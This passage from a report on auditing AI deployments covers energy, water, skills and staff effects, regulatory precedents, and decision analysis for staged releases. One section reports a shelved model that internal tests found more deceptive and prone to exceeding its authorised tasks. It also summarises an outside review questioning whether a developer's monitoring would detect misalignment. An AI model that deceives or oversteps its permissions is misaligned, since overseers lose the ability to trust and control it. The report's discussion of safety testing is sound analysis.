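Several trial participants said Copilot helped them with difficulties related to disability or neurodiversity, which was not why the departments had bought it. One with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". Another, who has a hearing disability, could relax in meetings because Copilot kept a record. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, neurodiverse staff were more satisfied than others and more likely to recommend the tool.

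The interviews are more convincing than the statistics. The department compared seven groups on two measures and counted results as significant at the 90% level. Three of the 14 tests passed, but one or two could be expected to pass by chance. A department could follow this up by tracking retention and promotion among disabled staff with and without a licence.

### The completed inventory

In the table, "high" confidence would require measurements from this deployment and a suitable comparison. "Medium" means that measurements from similar systems broadly agree, and "low" means that the evidence is conflicting estimates, users' reports or evidence from other occupations.

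| Effect over one year | Amount | What to monitor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, chat only | 10.6–49 MWh | Energy per document used | Medium |
| Electricity, if 1% of prompts are agent tasks | 76 MWh | Agent tasks, including failed attempts | Low |
| Water | 11–1,980 m³ | Use at data centres and power stations | Low |
| Emissions, chat only | 1.5–50 tonnes CO2 equivalent | Electricity by location, and hardware | Low |
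| Metals and minerals | 7 kg antimony equivalent | Hardware used and its lifetime | Low |
| Share of model training | Blank | Training emissions and lifetime use | None |
| Toxicity and supply-chain working conditions | Not assessed | Suppliers' audits | None |
| Errors that reach the public (malfunction) | Blank | Errors in a monthly sample of documents | Low |
| Checking and extra tasks | Blank | Minutes, from a quarterly diary | Low |
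| Loss of skill | Blank | Scores on work done without AI | Low |
| Changes to junior jobs | Blank | Recruitment and share of first drafts | Low |
| Support for disabled staff (benefit) | Blank | Retention and promotion | Low |

Only the physical rows contain numbers, but a rough conversion into money suggests that the physical effects are not the largest. British government guidance values a tonne of emissions at very roughly £300, so 50 tonnes would cost about £15,000. If each person spent one extra minute a day on checking, at £25 an hour, the cost would be £1.8 million. Money is only one way to weight the effects, but the gap is large enough that the department would learn more from measuring checking time than from refining the carbon figure.

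The table doesn't show how the effects vary among the 20,000 staff. People in legal and policy roles, where exact wording matters, told the Department for Business and Trade that Copilot was of limited use to them. They may have more checking to do for a smaller benefit, so the department should break down the figures for people by profession and grade.

A single year is also too short for some of the entries. Staff who trained before the assistant arrived may keep their skills for years, and a shortage of experienced officials might appear only when they retire. Other entries will go out of date quickly. Microsoft changed Copilot's features and renamed one of its apps during the three-month trial, and the models available in December 2026 are far more capable than those the civil servants tested. The error reports from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to a deployment today, and each row should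 include the date of its evidence and the version of the assistant it describes.

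## How could an inventory change a deployment decision?

Managers may learn from an inventory that a writing assistant for their staff will use up to 49 MWh a year and that nobody has tested its effect on skills. They still have to decide whether to buy it, and the inventory affects that decision only if someone has a reason or duty to act on its entries. Governments and buyers have created such reasons and duties for other products and projects, mainly in five ways.

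| Route | Precedent | Possible use for the housing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Energy labels on appliances | The supplier publishes the electricity used per thousand answers |
| Comparison in procurement | EU rules for public bodies that buy batteries | The office gives marks to bids under which fewer tenants give up |
| Legal limit | France's carbon limits for new buildings | A law caps the electricity used per answered question |
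| Conditions with monitoring | Scottish data centres that must take less water when a river runs low | The contract ends if more than 5% of tenants give up |
| Refusal | The data centre in County Mayo that lost its permission | The office keeps the telephone line and buys nothing |

Disclosure is the cheapest route, and it can work at scale. Fernandez and colleagues cite an estimate that Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, has helped to save 5 trillion kWh of electricity and 4 billion tonnes of emissions. The estimate comes from the agency behind the label and depends on assumptions about what people would otherwise have bought. A label also works only if its reader can choose another product, as someone buying a fridge can. A tenant with a broken boiler can't choose which chatbot the housing office uses, so the office needs the figures before it signs the contract.

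The office has that opportunity during procurement. The EU's Batteries Regulation includes green procurement requirements for public bodies that buy batteries or products containing them, according to GZS's *Batteries and waste batteries*, a summary from Slovenia's chamber of commerce. Mistral AI wants a similar approach for AI, with a scoring system based on published footprints and procurement criteria that include a model's size and efficiency. Size alone doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so the office would do better to ask each bidder for the electricity used per tenant whose question the chatbot resolved.

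### Batteries: from declarations to a maximum

The EU plans to introduce a legal limit on the carbon footprint of batteries in three stages. Under Article 7 of its battery regulation, manufacturers must first declare the carbon footprint of each battery model from each factory. They must later label each battery with a performance class, similar to the energy class on a fridge. Finally, they may no longer sell batteries whose footprint exceeds a maximum. Rizos and Vu (2024), in *Compliance with the EU's carbon footprint requirements for electric vehicle batteries*, describe these requirements as the first of their kind in the world.

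The functional unit is one kWh of the energy the battery delivers over its expected life. If a car battery causes 4,500 kg of emissions and will deliver 75,000 kWh before it wears out, its footprint is 4,500 / 75,000 = 0.06 kg per kWh. With the same emissions, a battery that lasts twice as long has half the footprint per kWh, so more durable batteries have lower footprints, although the manufacturer has to forecast the lifetime. Manufacturers cannot use carbon offsets to lower the figure.

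For electric car batteries, the regulation set this timetable:

| Stage | Deadline for the Commission's detailed rules | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| Performance class | February 2025 | August 2026 |
| Maximum | August 2026 | February 2028 |

Each stage starts on the date shown or a set period after its detailed rules enter into force, whichever is later. The period is 12 months for the declaration and 18 months for the other two stages. The Commission published a draft of the calculation method in April 2024 but had not adopted it by July 2026, according to *The EU battery passport* (2026), an article by the battery manufacturer ElevenEs. If the rules for the declaration entered into force on 1 January 2027, manufacturers would have to comply from 1 January 2028, almost three years later than planned. The February 2028 date for the maximum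 can't be met either, because its rules would have had to be in force by August 2026.

The regulation also requires each of these batteries to have a "passport", an electronic record opened with a QR code, from 18 February 2027. In guidance published in August 2026, the Commission told manufacturers to leave the carbon fields empty at first (*Why the EU's Battery Passport Is Smaller Than You Were Told* (2026)). CDX, a compliance data service, likewise lists carbon declarations and labels among the items outside the February 2027 requirements. For e-bike batteries, the method is still only a technical proposal, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in November 2026 (*E-bike batteries* (2026)).

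The delay has itself caused problems for manufacturers and auditors. Newcastle University's *The EU battery carbon footprint rules need urgent attention* (2025) summarises a *Nature Energy* article by researchers and staff of the testing company TÜV SÜD. They found the draft unclear about system boundaries, data ownership and how auditors should check the results. Manufacturers were reluctant to spend money on a method that might change, and auditors kept having to revise their programmes.

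A regulator of AI could still copy the order of the stages. Declarations show what the market can achieve before anyone has to choose a limit, and a regulator who wanted to cap the electricity used per answer today would have published figures from only a few companies. The timing would transfer less well, because the Commission will review the battery classes every three years, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. Classes for AI would need to update automatically, for example by ranking each model against the others on sale that year.

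ElevenEs objects to the cost of the battery passport, because a manufacturer needs data from each factory, verified by a third party, however few batteries the factory makes. If that costs €500,000 a year, a company that sells 100 GWh of batteries pays half a cent per kWh of capacity, while one that sells 1 GWh pays 50 cents. ElevenEs wants the EU to postpone the passport until European producers have grown, which would suit its own business, but the arithmetic is sound. Small organizations that use AI face the same problem. A housing office with 5,000 tenants cannot afford an LCA of a language model, but the model's developer can do one and spread the cost over millions of users.

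### France's carbon limits for buildings

France already uses LCAs to decide whether to permit new buildings. Its RE2020 regulation has applied to new homes, offices and schools since 2022. The developer adds up the emissions from a building's materials, equipment and energy use over 50 years, and the authorities will not approve a building whose emissions exceed the limits, according to the ministère de la Transition écologique's *RE 2020 le CO2 change la donne*. The limits tightened in 2025 and will tighten again in 2028 and 2031.

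There is some evidence that practice has changed. Novabuild's *RE2020 Cap sur 2028* (2026) found that the carbon impact of construction had fallen by 20% in its sample of buildings, without a boom in wood and other plant-based materials. Some of this fall may come from changes in the data rather than in the buildings. Rivaton's *Rapport sur l'évaluation de la réglementation environnementale 2020* (2025), an evaluation for the housing minister, concluded that the official data overstate the emissions from many components. A developer who replaces a pessimistic default value with a manufacturer's own figure gets a lower total for the same building.

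Rivaton also estimated that the limits would raise investment costs by 11% between 2022 and 2031. Other things being equal, France would build 211,000 fewer homes between 2022 and 2035, with a range of 118,000 to 342,000. The expected saving was 7.9 million tonnes of emissions, or 1.2% of the country's carbon footprint, but because the data were overstated, the real saving could be 15–25% smaller. Limiting one side effect can therefore cause other large ones, and whether the regulation is worthwhile depends on the value placed on a tonne of avoided emissions and on a home.

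Rivaton's most useful finding for AI is that property developers can meet the carbon limits by sacrificing qualities that the regulation does not measure, such as ceiling height, daylight, quiet and outdoor space. For example, a flat without a balcony needs less concrete. In response, the government will loosen the carbon limit for buildings with generous outdoor space or high ceilings, according to the ministère de la Transition écologique's *Synthèse de la consultation publique du 19 janvier au 9 février 2026* (2026). After the consultation, officials lowered the threshold for the outdoor space exception from 15% of the floor area to 10%. They rejected a minimum depth for balconies because it would have complicated the rules further. Some respondents warned that the exceptions could mainly benefit expensive developments.

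A cap on the electricity used per answer would encourage the same behaviour. The supplier of the housing chatbot could meet it by shortening answers or splitting one reply into two. A better functional unit removes the easiest tricks, because a tenant still waiting for a repair has not received the service, however many answers the chatbot gave. The office could also check a random sample of conversations for something it had not announced in advance. It will not anticipate every trick, so it also needs to look at complaints about matters no target covers.

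Rivaton also objects to absolute limits that ignore measurement error. Suppose the limit is 640 kg per square metre and the margin of error is 10%. A building that scores 630 passes and one that scores 650 fails, although the second may well cause lower emissions. The American threshold for corn ethanol had the same weakness. An authority can reduce the problem by using the limit to decide which projects need a closer look, and refusing outright only those that exceed it by more than the margin of error.

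The measuring method can also change after the limit is set. In July 2025 the housing ministry presented a proposal to raise the limits for 2022–2024 by 40 kg per square metre, about 5%, while keeping the planned reductions (ministère du Logement (2025)). Any limit for AI would need a similar way to be adjusted, because otherwise a revised estimate of hardware emissions could suddenly make a compliant model illegal.

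### Paying for a low footprint

The United States uses LCA to decide how much to pay producers of clean hydrogen. ICCT's *Final regulations for the Section 45V clean hydrogen production tax credit* (2025) gives the rates for plants that meet rules on wages and apprenticeships:

| Emissions per kg of hydrogen (kg CO2 equivalent) | Tax credit per kg |
|---|---|
| 2.5 to 4 | $0.60 |
| 1.5 to less than 2.5 | $0.75 |
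| 0.45 to less than 1.5 | $1.00 |
| Less than 0.45 | $3.00 |

A plant above 4 kg gets no credit, while the others can claim the credit for ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress avoided a common dispute by writing the system boundary into the law, so plants cannot choose their own. Analysts use Argonne National Laboratory's GREET model and count emissions only up to the point of production, which excludes emissions from transporting the hydrogen (Federal Register, 2025).

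Because the credit jumps from one rate to the next, producers have a strong incentive to manipulate the result. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year receives $10 million if it emits 0.46 kg per kg of hydrogen and $30 million if it emits 0.44 kg. The difference in emissions is only 200 tonnes a year, so the government pays $100,000 for each tonne avoided. If the credit fell evenly from $3 at zero emissions to nothing at 4 kg, the same improvement would earn an extra $150,000, and an exaggerated claim would be worth much less.

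The Treasury's main defence is verification. An unrelated third party must check all production, according to *Treasury and IRS Finalize Clean Hydrogen Production Credit Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. Each certificate for clean electricity has its own number, and a producer can use it only once. An AI supplier that claims to run on wind power could face the same checks.

Producers had little time to use the finished rules. Congress created the credit in August 2022, but the final regulations did not appear until January 2025. H2Tech's *US confirms early sunset for hydrogen tax credits* reports that six months later Congress brought the deadline for starting construction forward by five years, to the end of 2027. Fernandez and colleagues cite the credit as a model for AI policy. It is a good model for setting a method in advance, but it also shows that an incentive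 may end before it leads companies to build anything.

### What buyers and regulators of AI use now

A housing office choosing a chatbot today can compare prices and accuracy, and will probably check security and data protection. It has few comparable figures on energy use and almost none on effects on skills or access to help. European data protection law already links one kind of assessment to a decision. An organisation must consult the regulator before it starts if its own assessment shows that a high risk to people's privacy or other rights would remain after safeguards.

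The EU's AI Act has begun to generate energy data, but the data are not intended for buyers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had to keep technical documentation that includes a model's known or estimated energy consumption. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. On the form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers record the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the amount of computation the trained model needs to perform a benchmark task. Developers that have not measured the energy may estimate it from the computing resources used. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

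The documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Developers must give other information to companies that build products on their models, but it does not include the energy figures. The form also omits water and hardware manufacturing. Fernandez and colleagues argue that public bodies should define a standard method based on LCA, because developers have commercial reasons to withhold such data.

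Current rules send a model's energy data only to the authorities, which makes it harder to answer the objection that nobody is responsible when one model serves many uses. The same model may answer tenants' questions for a housing office, summarise medical notes and help an oil company drill. Its developer does not know how the tenants are affected, and the office cannot measure the energy used to train it. The developer and the office can divide the assessment, as cell suppliers and carmakers will have to do for batteries. The developer would report the environmental burden of training the model and of producing a standard answer. The office would count the answers the model gives and assess the effects on its tenants and staff. It needs the energy data to do its part.

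Some effects, such as the closure of service counters around the country, become visible only across many deployments. A national authority could collect the offices' inventories and look for patterns. The developer may be best placed to detect effects on users' mental health. For example, only OpenAI could have estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week.

### The harms that safety frameworks count

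Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have their own procedures for deciding whether to release a model. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, tests for detecting them, and the safeguards each level of capability requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems without human researchers. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covers harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

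The frameworks mostly cover misuse and malfunctions. They leave out electricity and water, working conditions in the supply chain, lost jobs, lost skills and the closure of counters. OpenAI's criteria help explain why. A harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, measurable and either sudden or irreversible.

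Such a narrow list has advantages, because developers have limited time for testing before a release, and a weapon that kills thousands is a better reason to stop a model than a few hundred tonnes of emissions. But requiring harm to be sudden or irreversible can exclude gradual harm, however large. If a chatbot made one in 10,000 of its billion users dependent on it, 100,000 people would be affected without any single event that would count under the framework.

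OpenAI addresses some of these effects elsewhere. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but these tests, like its self-harm tests, grade only the model's replies.

### Government access before release

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing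 system in practice.

A government that can delay a model has much more power over its deployment than people who read a label. However, the public cannot judge how the government uses that power. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without knowing the criteria, developers cannot design models to meet them, and residents near a data centre cannot tell whether anyone considered the effects on them.

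Thirty days would be enough to check a developer's energy figures, but not to measure lost skills or dependence. American and British government institutes already audit models before release, focusing on what the models can do. Fernandez and colleagues propose adding data on resource use to these audits. This would take little extra work, because the auditors are already running the model.

### A shelved model and an outside review

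Internal tests can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

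The case shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay when a test produces a clear result and someone has the authority to act on it. It is weaker evidence about side effects, because deception and exceeding permissions are malfunctions. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model with slightly better results would have passed.

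A company that waits for an assessment can lose customers to competitors that skip it. While OpenAI waited, its customers could buy other companies' models. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. A voluntary standard can therefore weaken when competition is strongest. The battery rules are less vulnerable to this because the maximum will apply to every new electric car battery sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. A housing office can do the same on a small scale by requiring an inventory from every bidder.

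Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning as well as its test results. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's training methods or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

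The reason the risk is low affects the next decision. If safeguards keep it low, Anthropic could release a more capable model with the same safeguards, but if it is low because the models cannot yet do much damage, a more capable model needs a new assessment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, METR thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A review of a chatbot supplier's inventory would likewise be more useful if the reviewer could see the usage logs.

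### What is it worth to find out first?

Managers usually have to decide while parts of the inventory are still blank. Suppose a deployment will turn out well with a probability of 0.8, for a net benefit of 10, or badly with a probability of 0.2, for a net loss of 30. The units could be hundreds of thousands of euros. Its expected value is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 8 − 6 = 2

The expected value of deploying is 2, which is above zero, so a manager who goes by expected value would deploy. If a perfect study could reveal the outcome in advance, the manager would deploy in the good case and refuse in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The study is therefore worth up to 8 − 2 = 6, and a manager should reject it if its price and the loss from waiting total more than 6.

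Real studies make mistakes. If the study detects the bad case three times out of four and wrongly condemns one good deployment in ten, the expected value of following its advice is:

0.8 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.25 × (−30) = 7.2 − 1.5 = 5.7

The study is now worth up to 3.7. This answers the objection about cost and delay by limiting how much assessment is reasonable. It also helps managers choose which blank entry to fill first. Information has no value if every plausible result would lead to the same decision. For the civil service assistant, a more precise carbon figure would probably not change the purchase, but measuring checking time might. Canada's impact levels use a cruder version of this idea, with more duties for systems that score higher.

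The probabilities in this calculation may be little more than guesses, so a manager can instead work out the probability at which the decision changes. If p is the chance of the bad outcome, the deployment breaks even when 10(1 − p) = 30p, or p = 0.25. Two advisers who put the risk at 5% and 20% do not have to settle their disagreement, because both figures support deployment. If their estimates are 20% and 30%, further study is worth considering.

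A more cautious manager might choose the option with the best worst case. That rule favours refusal here, since the worst result is 0 for refusing and −30 for deploying. But it would still favour refusal if the risk were one in a million, so it suits only harms that the city would not accept however large the benefit. Expected value, by contrast, lets many small benefits outweigh an eviction, as a single score does. The office could first rule out options that risk unacceptable harms, then compare the expected values of the rest.

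### When a staged release does better than a longer study

In a staged release, an organisation gives the system to a small share of users, measures the effects and then decides whether to expand. Suppose the good and bad outcomes in the example build up evenly over ten months, so full use brings +1 a month in the good case and −3 in the bad one. The manager can deploy now, spend three months on the imperfect study described above, or give the system to 10% of users for three months. Assume that the staged release reveals which case is true, because it measures real use, and that the manager can't recover any benefit missed while waiting.

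For the staged release, the first three months bring 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3 in the good case and 0.1 × 3 × (−3) = −0.9 in the bad one. Only in the good case does the manager then expand the release for seven more months, so the expected value is 0.8 × (0.3 + 7) + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 5.66. The table compares this with the other options, and with a case where the whole loss of 30 occurs as soon as anyone uses the system.

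| Option | Harm builds up evenly | All harm occurs at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to everyone now | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Study for three months, then decide | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Release to 10% for three months, then decide | 5.7 | −0.2 |

The staged release works best when harm grows with the number of users, becomes visible quickly and stops when the office switches the system off. Long waits and wrong answers about rent fit this description. The study works better when even a small release can cause the full damage. For instance, a developer cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it, and an agent that controls part of a power grid could cause a blackout on its first day.

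Neither option works for slow effects. Three months is too short for housing officers to forget tenancy law, so the office would have to keep testing them after it expanded the service. A partial release can also hide effects that depend on scale. The telephone line stays open for everyone while 10% of tenants try the chatbot, so the pilot can't show what happens when the line closes. The office could decide on the closure separately, after piloting it in one district.

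The conditions have to be in the contract before the pilot begins. For the housing chatbot, they could include the largest acceptable share of tenants who give up, how staff skills will be measured, who will check both, and the office's right to stop without paying for the rest of the term. The supplier should also have to announce any change of model. Without an agreed threshold, managers who have already promised savings could explain away a bad result, much as developers in EIA can call a remaining impact insignificant.
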